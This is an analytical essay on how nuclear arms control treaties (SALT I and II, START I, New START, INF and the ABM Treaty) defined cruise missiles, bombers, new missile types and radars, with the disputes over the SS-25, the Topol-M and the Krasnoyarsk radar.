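The cruise missile that the United States was developing in the 1970s was about six metres long and half a metre across, and had flown more than 2,000 miles (3,200 km) in tests. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, describes versions for aircraft, submarines and ground launchers with the same engine and guidance system. An observer could not reliably work out a cruise missile's range or type of warhead by inspecting it from outside, watching its test flights or noting what carried it.

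SALT II's 600 km line nevertheless depended on range, which the treaty defined as the furthest a missile could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel. A test flight beyond 600 km showed that a missile was over the line, and the type rule extended that result to all others of its type. A shorter-range version was exempt from this rule only if its external design set it apart. Tests could prove that a missile's range exceeded 600 km but not that it fell short, because the owner might have ended a short flight early.

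Under the *START I Treaty*, too, the owner had to show that a cruise missile was not nuclear. A long-range air-launched cruise missile counted as nuclear if its type had flown from a heavy bomber by the end of 1988. A newer type could count as conventional only if the other side could distinguish it from the nuclear ones.

The definition of a cruise missile could also have covered unarmed pilotless aircraft, such as reconnaissance drones. Moscow wanted to limit their number. In early 1979 the State Department told Soviet leaders that the United States would not accept a limit and still preferred to distinguish these aircraft from cruise missiles by visible design features. It also offered to ban converting either type into the other. Under the treaty, a pilotless aircraft is not a cruise missile if it is unarmed and looks different from one, and neither side may convert such an aircraft into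 a long-range cruise missile or vice versa.

This left no obvious category for an armed pilotless aircraft that returns to base. The INF Treaty of 1987 had the same gap. It defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and banned ground-launched ones that deliver weapons within the treaty's range limits. In the 2010s Russia argued that American armed drones such as the Reaper fitted this description. American officials replied that drones, unlike missiles, land and fly again, and that the treaty had never restricted such aircraft. The dispute was still unresolved when the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

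Russia had the stronger argument on the literal wording, since the definition does not mention a one-way flight. The American reading better fits the treaty's purpose, which was to eliminate a class of missiles that the two sides had deployed or planned for Europe. A rule based on a visible feature could have settled the question. A Reaper has an undercarriage, which a satellite can photograph and which shows that the aircraft is meant to return. But neither country had armed drones of this kind in 1987, and the treaty included no clause exempting aircraft with an undercarriage.

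### One bomber with 20 cruise missiles

After the parties agreed which aircraft were heavy bombers, they still had to decide how much each one should count. American bombers could carry up to 20 long-range cruise missiles, and the three treaties differed widely in how they counted a bomber with a full load of nuclear-armed ones.

| Treaty | One bomber with 20 cruise missiles | 100 such bombers, with 2,000 missiles | What the rule rewarded |
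|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II | 1 delivery vehicle; no warhead count | 100 delivery vehicles | Filling every rack |
| START I | 1 delivery vehicle and 10 warheads | 100 delivery vehicles and 1,000 warheads | Bombers over missiles, and bombs over cruise missiles |
| New START | 1 delivery vehicle and 1 warhead | 100 delivery vehicles and 100 warheads | Putting as many weapons as possible on bombers |

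SALT II counted a bomber carrying 20 long-range cruise missiles the same as a bomber carrying one. The negotiators therefore added two rules to limit how many a bomber could carry. No bomber of a type listed in the treaty could carry more than 20, and the average across all of a country's bombers equipped with these missiles could not exceed 28.

The higher average allowed a future aircraft to carry many more missiles. A country that used its full allowance of 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles could still have 120 cruise-missile bombers, carrying up to 3,360 missiles in total. If 100 of those bombers were B-52s with 20 missiles each, the other 20 could carry 68 each, provided they were of a new type. The United States had wanted to keep that option, and in the same 1979 message it refused to state that it had no plans to put more than 20 on any aircraft.

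START I did count warheads, but it counted fewer than many bombers could carry. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and each of the first 180 Soviet ones as eight, although a Soviet bomber could carry up to 16. Beyond those numbers, a bomber counted at its full load, so the 150th American bomber added ten warheads to the total and the 151st added 20. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, even with 16 or more weapons on board. Ballistic missiles got no such reduction under the general rule, which counted each type at the largest number of warheads its owner had tested on it.

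New START counted the actual warheads on missiles, which worked because inspectors could check a sample. The same method would have given zero for bombers, since neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on them day to day. The negotiators therefore agreed to count each bomber as one warhead. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, pointed out that the official totals therefore did not reflect how many warheads each country had deployed. On 5 February 2018 the United States had 36 deployed B-52s with nuclear equipment, which counted as 36 warheads toward the limit of 1,550 but could have carried 720 cruise missiles.

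### Conversions that Russia could not confirm

Both START treaties let a country take a bomber out of the nuclear count without scrapping it, and both left room for argument about what that required. During the START I talks, the Soviet side wanted "not equipped" for nuclear weapons to mean that an aircraft could not be equipped for them. The final text excluded that reading. Each country chose its own distinguishing features, although the American negotiators accepted a responsibility to choose "meaningful" ones. The visible feature now showed only how an aircraft was equipped, whereas SALT II had required it to show what the aircraft could do.

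New START's wording was closer to the old Soviet position. An owner could remove a launcher or bomber from the count by "rendering" it "incapable" of using nuclear weapons, in a way the other side could confirm. But the methods it allowed were much milder than those of START I, which had required the owner to cut out a submarine's launch tubes. New START let the owner disable the tubes and leave them in place. Podvig wrote in *New START controversies* (2018) that, as he understood it, Russia had contributed to this change by complaining about the cost of the older procedures.

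The United States used these rules to convert 41 B-52H bombers and 56 Trident launch tubes, four on each of 14 submarines. On 5 February 2018, the deadline for meeting the treaty's limits, Russia objected that it could not confirm that the converted bombers and tubes were incapable of a nuclear role. It repeated the complaint that October, with the same figures (TASS, 2018). VOA's *Russia Says It Met Nuclear Limits, Questions US Compliance* (2018) reports that the State Department answered that its procedures were "in full compliance with its Treaty obligations" and offered to keep discussing technical questions.

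The disputed weapons mattered most for the limit of 800 on deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers together. The United States had declared exactly 800. If the 97 converted launchers and bombers had counted as non-deployed, the total would have been 897.

According to Podvig, the Americans had removed the gas generators that push a missile out of its tube and bolted the covers shut. They did not dispute that a crew could reverse this, but argued that the treaty never required an irreversible conversion and that Russian inspectors could keep checking the tubes while the treaty was in force. Podvig at first thought Russia was probably right and suggested pouring concrete into the tubes. He softened that view when a reader pointed out that the treaty's protocol lists removing gas generators as an acceptable method, though he still thought Russia had a point.

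The procedure for challenging a conversion did not help much. A country that found a method ambiguous could ask for a demonstration, and Podvig's *New START reductions completed* (2018) notes that Russia's concerns led to one. But the treaty did not give the observing country a right to reject the method.

Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, warned in 2019 that the converted weapons might carry 1,286 warheads "in the worst-case scenario", according to MPR News' *Russian official* (2019). That would have nearly doubled the number New START allowed. He seems to have been assuming full loads, since eight warheads on each of 56 missiles and 20 on each of 41 bombers come to 1,268. Under the treaty's counting rule, each bomber counted as one warhead, so the total would have been 489. Bomber weapons, which the treaty did not try to count individually, made up almost two-thirds of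 the full-load total.

Russia also complained about four American training silos. The United States had declared them under START I but not under New START, which covered only "full-scale" training launchers. The silos were replicas that could not fire a missile, and Podvig largely agreed with the United States. He still thought it should explain why the silos no longer counted and let Russian officials see them in person.

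The bomber conversions would be cheap to undo. The US Air Force estimates that restoring nuclear weapons to some of its B-52s would cost $4.5 million (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). Russia was therefore right that the conversions were reversible, but the treaty allowed reversible conversions, as the United States argued. The two governments extended New START in February 2021 without settling the dispute. The American answer relied on Russia's right to inspect the converted weapons, and that right ended with the treaty in February 2026.

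## Definition by measured difference: when a missile is a new type

SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but let both sides modernise the missiles inside them. Either side could replace an old missile with a far more powerful one and stay within the limit. Visible features did little to distinguish an old design with better electronics from a different weapon. The negotiators turned to measurements and had to agree on how much change would make a missile new.

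### The "heavy" missile that nobody defined

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones. It did not define "heavy", because the Soviet delegation would not accept a definition. So the American delegation stated unilaterally that the United States would treat any ICBM as heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM then in service on either side (the Soviet SS-11).

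The Soviet Union soon began replacing SS-11s with the SS-19, a much larger missile that carried six warheads. The U.S. State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2005) gives a total throw-weight of 609 tonnes for 140 SS-19s, or 4,350 kg each. By the same calculation, the American Minuteman III had a throw-weight of 1,150 kg. The SS-19 was the kind of missile the American statement was meant to exclude, but deploying it did not violate the treaty because Moscow had never agreed to that statement.

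The Americans worried about throw-weight because a missile that can lift more can carry more warheads. Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), writes that participants in the American debate of the late 1970s often assumed the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90 percent of America's ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of its 1,400. American submarines, bombers and surviving ICBMs could still have destroyed more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy's value, but critics of SALT II were more concerned about the vulnerable silos.

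SALT I also limited the silos themselves. Neither side was to increase their dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent, but the wording left room for argument over whether a silo could grow in both width and depth. The difference is large, because a silo is roughly a cylinder and its volume depends on the square of its diameter:

- 15 percent deeper, same width: 1.15 times the volume, or 15 percent more.
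- 15 percent wider, same depth: 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.3225, or about 32 percent more.
- 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper: 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52, or 52 percent more.

SALT II adopted the middle result. It bars each side from increasing a silo's original internal volume by more than 32 percent, but lets each choose how to divide the increase between width and depth. "Original" means the silo's dimensions on 26 May 1972, or when it became operational if that was later, so a side cannot enlarge a silo by 32 percent and then start again from the new size.

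SALT II set the threshold for a "heavy" ICBM just above the SS-19, the heaviest light ICBM in service when the two leaders signed. The negotiators accepted the missile that had caused the dispute but ruled out a bigger successor in the light class. The threshold also left room for the MX, a large American missile then in development, whose throw-weight is listed as 3,950 kg in the 2005 data.

The definition of throw-weight also had to specify where a rocket ends and its payload begins. Under the treaty, a device that aims a single reentry vehicle counts as payload if it can add no more than 1,000 metres per second to the vehicle's velocity.

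### Five percent, up or down

The Carter administration first proposed banning all new types of ICBM, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). The Soviet Union refused, and the two sides settled on one new light type each. This allowed the United States to build the MX and the Soviet Union to build a new missile with either one warhead or several. Ralph Earle, the last head of the American delegation, later called the restriction only "a gesture" toward the limits on quality that Washington had wanted.

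Under SALT II, an ICBM is a new type if it differs from every ICBM flight-tested by 1 May 1979 in any one of these respects:

- the number of stages;
- the type of propellant (liquid or solid) in any stage;
- the length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, by more than 5 percent.

The fixed date kept small upgrades from adding up to a large one. If each version only had to stay within 5 percent of the one before, five successive upgrades could have raised a missile's throw-weight by 28 percent (1.05 to the fifth power) without any of them counting as a new type. AI developers often release models in small steps, so they could exploit a moving baseline in the same way.

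The two sides argued longest over missiles that became smaller. In early 1979 the Soviet side wanted to allow decreases of up to 20 percent, while the Americans insisted on a limit of 5 percent in both directions. Increases mattered less for the largest missiles, because separate ceilings already stopped the SS-19 and SS-18 from growing. Using the later figure of 4,350 kg for the SS-19, the American rule would have allowed a "modernised" version as light as about 4,130 kg, and the Soviet rule one as light as 3,480 kg. Better guidance and smaller warheads can more than make up for the lost weight. The State Department told Moscow that a 20 percent allowance would permit a broad range of new designs that were only "ostensibly" modified versions of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19.

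The final text kept the American figure but added exceptions for some weight reductions. A missile could carry fewer reentry vehicles or decoys than in earlier tests, even if that cut its weight by more than 5 percent. For example, a missile that carried six 300 kg reentry vehicles and had a total throw-weight of 3,000 kg could fly with three of them. Its throw-weight would fall by 30 percent, but it would still count as the old type.

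It could also carry less propellant, but only if the whole decrease came from carrying fewer reentry vehicles or decoys. Without that condition, a state could have presented a smaller missile as an old one with partly empty tanks.

SALT II set a separate baseline for each side's one new type of missile. The baseline was the missile's measurements at its 25th test launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, and the missile could not differ from them by more than 5 percent afterwards. During the last twelve of those launches, the measurements could not vary by more than 10 percent from one another, which stopped a state from testing several designs under one name. The treaty made existing missiles the standard of comparison without listing their measurements or fixing them in a similar way.

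### The SS-25 and the missile from the 1960s

The Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a missile with several warheads, in October 1982, and told the United States that this was its one permitted new type. In February 1983 it tested a smaller, single-warhead missile, which NATO called the SS-25 and which was known in Russian as Topol. A U.S. State Department paper compares it to the American Minuteman II. Moscow said the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13, a single-warhead missile developed in the 1960s and deployed only in small numbers.

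The Federation of American Scientists' page on the SS-25, *RT-2PM*, instead traces it to a line of mobile missiles that included the SS-16 and SS-20. Moscow would have had trouble naming the SS-16 as its predecessor, because SALT II banned production of that missile. The order to develop the SS-25 dates from July 1977, almost two years before Brezhnev signed the treaty. But ancestry was not part of the test, so a missile from a different design bureau could pass as an SS-13 if it had the same number of stages and type of propellant and stayed within 5 percent on the four measurements.

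American officials said it did not. By 1985 they had two years of test flights to judge from, and Reagan found in that February's directive that the SS-25 was a prohibited second new type. Gertz (1986) reported that a further American study, based on more than 20 flights, described it as "a completely different missile". Nitze, by then Reagan's adviser on arms control, told the Los Angeles Times that it looked nothing like the SS-13, although appearance was not one of the treaty's criteria either. The specific charge concerned throw-weight, which the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated to be 50 percent greater for the SS-25 than for the SS-13, ten times the allowed difference.

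The Soviet government answered in June 1985 that the SS-13 was "being modernized in strict accordance" with the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. Moscow added that Washington was calling the missile new to justify its own MX and a second new missile, the Midgetman. A year later Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the throw-weight of the SS-13 and overestimated that of the SS-25.

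The first half of Akhromeyev's reply was hard to dismiss. Miller reported in *SALT Shakers* that, according to the Arms Control Association, the United States had less solid intelligence on the SS-13 than on newer and more important Soviet missiles. A percentage difference between two missiles depends on the figures for both, and American intelligence had paid little attention to the SS-13 when it was being tested.

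The second half concerned a missile that the Americans were watching closely, but the Soviet Union was hiding much of the evidence. Satellites can measure a missile's length and diameter if they see it in the open, but analysts have to work out its weight from its behaviour in flight. During a test, a missile radios instrument readings, called telemetry, to the ground, over 40 to 60 channels in the Soviet case. An analyst can divide an engine's thrust by the missile's acceleration to get the mass that the engine is pushing. When the last stage has nearly burned out, much of that mass is payload.

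The Soviet Union had encoded some of these channels since the mid-1970s, and it sharply increased the practice around 1981. American officials told the Washington Post that encoding was heaviest on the SS-25. *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which Reagan signed in 1987, describes Soviet missile telemetry as almost totally encrypted.

Officials of both the Carter and Reagan administrations conceded that deciding when encoding went beyond what SALT II allowed was a "judgment call". American secrecy had contributed to the vague wording. For several years US negotiators had orders not to mention telemetry, and a Soviet negotiator was the first to use the word. Earle thought the Soviets increased the encoding after the United States made clear that it would not ratify the treaty.

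### A second charge that did not need the SS-13

The United States also argued that the SS-25 would break SALT II even if it was a modernised SS-13. For existing types with one reentry vehicle and a device to aim it, the treaty required the reentry vehicle to weigh at least half the missile's throw-weight. If a missile can lift 1,000 kg but carries a 300 kg reentry vehicle, its owner could later add more warheads. Reagan's directive found that the SS-25's reentry vehicle weighed less than half.

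Under the American charges, the SS-25 violated the treaty either as one new type too many or as an existing type with too light a reentry vehicle. The second charge avoided the problem of the poor SS-13 data because it compared two weights on the same missile. But it still depended on the SS-25's throw-weight, which Akhromeyev said the Americans had overestimated. A 450 kg reentry vehicle, for example, would be 45 percent of a 1,000 kg throw-weight, which is too little, but 53 percent of an 850 kg throw-weight, which is enough.

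Later data show how far off the American estimate of the SS-13's throw-weight would have had to be for the Soviet claim to hold. The Federation of American Scientists gives the SS-25's throw-weight as 1,000 kg, so the SS-13's would have had to be at least 952 kg. The American claim that the SS-25 had 50 percent more throw-weight than the SS-13 implies about 667 kg for the older missile. The Federation also reports an American claim that the SS-25 had twice the SS-13's throw-weight, which implies 500 kg, so the American estimates also disagreed with each other.

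An error of that size was possible. If American analysts had underestimated the SS-13 by 16 percent and overestimated the SS-25 by 20 percent, a true difference of 5 percent would have looked like 50. The US Air Force had overestimated the Backfire's range by almost half. Still, the American charge was probably right. The Soviet explanation required errors in opposite directions on two missiles, and Moscow could have supported it by publishing the SS-13's measurements. In the 1970s it had shown that some suspicious silos held no missiles. How far the SS-25 exceeded the limit is less certain, as is the quality of the secret American evidence on the SS-13.

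The Standing Consultative Commission did not resolve the dispute. By June 1986, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had counted 72 deployed SS-25s, "each one a violation", and Reagan had cited the missile when he ended American observance of SALT II. The Soviet Union had 288 of them by 1991. They were mobile and hard to destroy, but with one warhead each they added little to the first-strike threat that Americans had feared from the SS-18 and SS-19. The new-type rule treated all new missiles alike, whether or not they increased that threat.

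### START I raises the threshold

SALT II limited the number of new missile types, so a state with a new missile had a reason to call it old. START I dropped that limit, but it attributed a number of warheads to each type and barred the owner from raising that number later. This gave an owner who wanted more warheads on a missile a reason to call it new.

The negotiators therefore made the label harder to earn. According to the official American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, they wanted a state to go through substantial engineering and flight-testing before it could claim a new type. A missile had to differ from every type already declared in at least one of these ways:

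- a different number of stages, or a different type of propellant in any stage;
- a launch weight at least 10 percent higher or lower;
- a length, either of the first stage or of the whole missile without its front section, at least 10 percent greater or smaller;
- a first-stage diameter at least 5 percent greater or smaller;
- a throw-weight at least 21 percent higher, together with a change of at least 5 percent in the length of the first stage.

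A missile could qualify as new by meeting a different criterion for each older type, for example by having more stages than one older type and a wider first stage than another. But the last criterion required both the throw-weight increase and the change in length relative to the same older missile. Moving a missile from a silo to a submarine did not make it a new type.

The throw-weight criterion was the last open issue in the treaty. Edward Rowny, an American general who had worked on both SALT and START, recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the Soviet side had refused to include throw-weight at all. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted it, with a threshold of 21 percent, over lunch with George H. W. Bush in London in July 1991, after a summit of the main industrial countries. Rowny was unhappy that Bush had written to Gorbachev beforehand and revealed the American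 bottom line on each remaining issue.

START I also dealt with the two weaknesses that had made the SS-25 dispute hard to settle. The parties exchanged technical data on every missile, and the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* explains that the starting throw-weights for existing types counted as "agreed". Each side had to exhibit its missiles so that the other could measure them. If a state claimed that a missile was new because of its launch weight, the other side could have the new and old missiles weighed. START I banned encoding telemetry, with limited exceptions.

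Inspectors could also measure things that satellites could not. During the INF negotiations, the Americans worried that a closed SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20, a shorter-range, three-warhead missile that the treaty would abolish. The Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors check by measuring the neutrons coming from the canister, since the SS-20's three warheads produce a different pattern from the SS-25's one.

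The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight* sets out how each side was to calculate a missile's throw-weight. For an existing type, it was the greatest throw-weight shown in any flight test, to the nearest 50 kg, and it could not rise more than 21 percent above its starting value. A new ICBM had to show in tests at least as much throw-weight as its owner calculated it could carry over 11,000 km, so a state could not keep the figure low by testing the missile with a partial load. If the other side disputed a declared value, that value stood until the treaty's commission resolved the dispute.

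### The Topol-M, old in the 1990s and new in 2007

The Topol-M, Russia's successor to the Topol (SS-25), came very close to START I's thresholds. Moscow had once presented the Topol as a version of the SS-13. Podvig's *Is RS-24 a new missile* (2007) reproduces the dimensions that Russia declared. In the last row, the Topol's throw-weight is the Federation of American Scientists' figure, and the Topol-M's comes from *Bulava has six warheads* (2006).

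| Measurement | Topol | Topol-M | Difference | START I threshold | SALT II threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | 3 | 3 | None | Any change | Any change |
| Launch weight | 45.1 t | 47.2 t | +4.7% | 10% | Over 5% |
| Length without front section | 18.5 m | 17.9 m | −3.2% | 10% | Over 5% (missile length) |
| First-stage length | 7.4 m | 6.9 m | −6.8% | 10%, or 5% with the throw-weight increase | None |
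| First-stage diameter | 1.80 m | 1.86 m | +3.3% | 5% | Over 5% (largest diameter) |
| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 1,200 kg | +20% | 21% increase, with the 5% change in first-stage length | Over 5% |

The Topol-M's throw-weight would have made it a new type under SALT II, but fell one percentage point short of the threshold under START I. Because START I recorded throw-weight in steps of 50 kg, 1,200 kg was the highest figure Russia could declare without crossing the 1,210 kg threshold.

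Podvig thought the definition was deliberately written so that the Topol-M could "pretend" to be a variant of the Topol, which it was not. The long Soviet resistance to a throw-weight criterion fits that explanation. The numbers do too, but they would also fit if the engineers had adjusted the missile to an existing rule.

The Russian and U.S. governments formally treated the Topol-M as a version of an existing missile, the Topol, which the treaty called the RS-12M. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* (1998), which draws on the treaty data for that January, identifies the Topol-M as the "RS-12M Variant 2". A U.S. Department of Defense list of agreements under START I includes one on exhibiting the "RS-12M ICBM, Variant 2".

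This seems to have changed the figures for the older missile too. The State Department's 2005 table lists 367.2 tonnes for 306 SS-25s, or 1,200 kg each rather than 1,000. The most likely reason is that every missile of a type counted at the greatest throw-weight any of them had shown, so the Topol-M's tests raised the value for the whole type.

The variant label limited the Topol-M to a single warhead, like the Topol. The missile could have carried more. The Bulava, a Russian submarine missile with a slightly lower throw-weight of 1,150 kg, was declared with six. On 29 May 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, which according to Podvig was a Topol-M with a new front section for up to six warheads. To deploy it legally, Russia had to call it a new type, although it had called the nearly identical Topol-M a variant of the Topol.

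Podvig saw one way to make that claim. If the RS-24's throw-weight exceeded 1,210 kg, it would pass the throw-weight criterion against the original Topol, because its first stage was more than 5 percent shorter. The size of that difference depended on how the parties measured the stage. The Topol's first stage was 8.10 metres long in the general data and the Topol-M's was 8.04, a difference of less than 1 percent. But to decide whether a missile was new, the treaty used roughly the length of the rocket motor alone, which differed by 6.8 percent.

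The claim also depended on using the Topol as the baseline. The RS-24's first stage was apparently no different from the Topol-M's, so no increase in throw-weight could have made it a new type relative to that missile. If the parties had started from the 1,200 kg that Russia was by then declaring for the Topol, the threshold would have been 1,452 kg. The treaty compared a new missile with each declared "type", and because Russia had declared the Topol-M as a variant, it could argue that the Topol was still the baseline.

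Russia could also put off the question. START I treated a new missile as a prototype, with no declared throw-weight or number of warheads, until its owner had deployed it or flight-tested more than 20. Podvig expected Russia to withhold the final figure until the treaty expired in December 2009. The United States did not challenge the RS-24, and he thought it had probably accepted the prototype explanation, since the Bush administration did not intend to extend the treaty.

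## Definition by declared purpose: the ABM Treaty's exemptions

A large radar is harder to classify by its physical features than a missile, because similar equipment can warn of an attack, track satellites or guide interceptors towards incoming warheads. The ABM Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles and left each side a small number of interceptors at agreed sites. Large radars offered the best early evidence of cheating, since they take years to build and satellites can photograph them. A chain of them across a country's interior would have suggested that its government was preparing a nationwide defence.

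### Where a radar stands and what it is for

Both sides needed radars to warn of attack, so the treaty could not ban them. Article VI allows new early-warning radars only along the edge of the national territory, facing outward. In the letter submitting the treaty to Richard Nixon, the State Department (1972) explained that this placement would minimise their usefulness for defending the interior. A coastal radar facing out to sea can detect approaching warheads but cannot follow them once they have passed over it towards a city inland.

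A separate rule covers phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and so can track many objects at once. Agreed Statement F, in the treaty's accompanying *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), limits a radar's "potential" to three million. Potential is the radar's average emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, so a radar that emits 10,000 watts through a 300-square-metre antenna is at the limit. The figure came from the smaller of two large radars that the United States was building in North Dakota. According to the State Department's letter, anything more powerful would have an inherent capacity for missile defence, even if it was built for air traffic control.

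Agreed Statement F then exempts radars that other articles of the treaty allow, such as early-warning radars on the edge of the country. It also exempts radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space" and radars used as national technical means. It sets no limit on the size, location or direction of these last two groups. An owner did not have to announce such a radar before building it or let anyone see inside.

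### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In mid-1983, American intelligence discovered a large phased-array radar under construction north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. It was about 740 km from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. In a February 1985 directive, Reagan found that the radar's siting, orientation and capability violated the treaty.

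The building itself was the best evidence against the Soviet explanation. It resembled eight other radars in the Soviet early-warning network. Its transmitter and receiver were set at an angle suited to detecting objects coming over the horizon, and nobody had a convincing reason to put a satellite tracker of that design in that place. It would, however, have filled a gap in the network, which the CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986) described as the last one in Soviet coverage against ballistic missiles.

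The Soviet government also argued that the radar's purpose would become clearer with time (Miller, *SALT Shakers*). But waiting would have defeated the point of the rule, because by the time the radar was working, the Soviet Union would have finished the part of a missile defence that takes longest to build, if it was building one.

The loophole Miller saw in Agreed Statement F is smaller than he thought, because the statement lifts only the limit on a radar's potential. Article VI still requires an early-warning radar to stand on the edge of the country, even if it also tracks satellites. The treaty's weakness was that it gave the other side no agreed way to prove that a radar was for early warning when its owner denied it.

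People who wanted to save the ABM Treaty did not believe the explanation either. The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon recalls in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) that Paul Warnke, Carter's former arms negotiator, testified at least twice that the radar was a violation. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, criticised Moscow in print, as did George Kennan and Robert McNamara. Their judgement is better evidence than the Reagan administration's because they had strong reasons to hope that the Soviet Union was complying.

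Krepon explains the choice of site by drawing on *The Big Five*, a 1995 book by two former Soviet experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. A legal radar covering the north-east would have had to stand somewhere like Norilsk, in the far north, where the weather was harsh and there was no infrastructure. The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose the inland site because it was cheaper. Space tracking became the cover story, which was partly true because an early-warning radar can also track satellites.

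Soviet officials admitted the violation among themselves well before they did so publicly. Katayev (1986), a Communist Party official who worked on arms control, wrote in an internal note that December that the radar contradicted Article VI because its antenna faced the country's interior, to cover attacks from the north-east.

Moscow's countercharge was stronger than its defence. The United States had put a new phased-array early-warning radar into service at Thule in Greenland and was building another at Fylingdales in England. Six senior Soviet officials pointed out in an internal memorandum, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, 1987), that Article VI did not allow such radars outside national territory. In its 1972 letter to Nixon, the State Department had also said that the article would prohibit future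 early-warning radars in other countries, but that existing ones would not be affected. Washington said it was only modernising old radars at both sites, and the Soviet Union was using much the same argument for the SS-25. Nobody disputed the Thule radar's purpose, so the question there was how far an owner could rebuild an exempt radar before it became a new one.

In September 1987 the Soviet government let a group from the U.S. Congress inspect the radar near Krasnoyarsk. The visitors found ordinary windows on most floors, an outside power supply and no protection against nuclear blast. The radar was reportedly designed to operate at about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency of modern radars that guide interceptors, and nuclear explosions in the atmosphere would easily have blinded it. The inspection eased the main military worry, that the radar would direct a battle against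 incoming warheads. It did not help the Soviet legal case, because everything the visitors saw was consistent with an early-warning radar built where the treaty did not allow one.

Moscow then tried to keep the building. The 1987 memorandum proposed, as a last resort, dismantling the equipment if both countries committed to staying in the treaty for ten years. At a review conference in Geneva in August 1988, a Soviet official informally suggested that the two countries run the radar together for deep-space tracking, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Americans insisted that the radar come down and declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until it did. They also threatened to call it a "material breach", which would have given them legal grounds for abandoning the treaty (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*).

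In September 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister and one of the memorandum's six signatories, admitted to James Baker, the American secretary of state, that the radar was for early warning and that his government had put it there for convenience and to save money. He said the government would dismantle it. A month later he told the Soviet legislature that the station was "an open violation" of the treaty (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Demolition had begun by May 1990 (Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

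Russia has since put an early-warning radar in the same region, at Yeniseysk. It began combat duty in December 2017, fifteen years after the ABM Treaty ended. This fits the explanation that Soviet planners wanted a convenient site and were not preparing a nationwide defence.

### Weapons that the drafters had not seen

The ABM Treaty also had to cover technologies that had not yet been invented. Article II defines an ABM system by its function, as any system for stopping strategic missiles, or parts of them, in flight, and describes such systems as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V bans developing, testing or deploying any ABM system based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Article III permits a few fixed sites.

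Agreed Statement D covers ABM systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. If either side created components for such a system that could substitute for interceptors, launchers or radars, the two would discuss specific limits in the Standing Consultative Commission and agree on them by amending the treaty.

For thirteen years both governments took the treaty to mean that a state could develop and test a laser weapon at a fixed site on land, but could not even test one in space. In March 1983 Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), whose planners wanted weapons in orbit. In October 1985 his administration said that the treaty allowed much more than the two governments had thought. People called the older interpretation "narrow" and the new one "broad".

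| Activity | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a laser weapon at a fixed test range on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing a laser weapon in space | Banned | Allowed |
| Deploying a laser weapon | Banned unless the parties amend the treaty | Banned unless the parties amend the treaty |
| Testing an interceptor rocket in space | Banned | Banned, since rockets were 1972 technology |

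Defense Department lawyers went further, arguing that one exotic component would exempt a whole system, including its ordinary rockets. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and supported the broad reading, rejected this argument because it would have made evasion easy.

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that Article II covers only the three components it lists. If it covered every future device, he reasoned, Article III alone would ban deploying lasers, and Agreed Statement D would be redundant. The statement also refers to systems that the parties might "create", which suggested to him that the parties were free to develop such systems.

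The word "currently" is the main problem for this argument, because it implies that the list could change. Agreed Statement D also calls the future devices "ABM systems", the term Article V uses for what it bans in space. The statement opens by referring to Article III, which concerns fixed sites on land, where both readings let a state develop and test new devices. The statement was not redundant either, because it separated devices that could replace a component such as a radar from those that would only assist one, which remained legal.

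Sofaer found in the negotiating record that Soviet negotiators had repeatedly resisted limits on future systems. They had asked how anyone could limit a technology without specifying it, and the American negotiators had orders not to say which technologies they had in mind. But the Soviet resistance mostly concerned deployment at fixed sites. In December 1971 a Soviet negotiator suggested linking the functional definition to the list of components with the words "consisting of". Raymond Garthoff, his American counterpart, reminded him that there could be future systems and proposed "currently consisting of". The Soviet delegation accepted this the next day. All the American negotiators except Nitze rejected the broad reading, and Nitze had defended the narrow one as late as May 1985.

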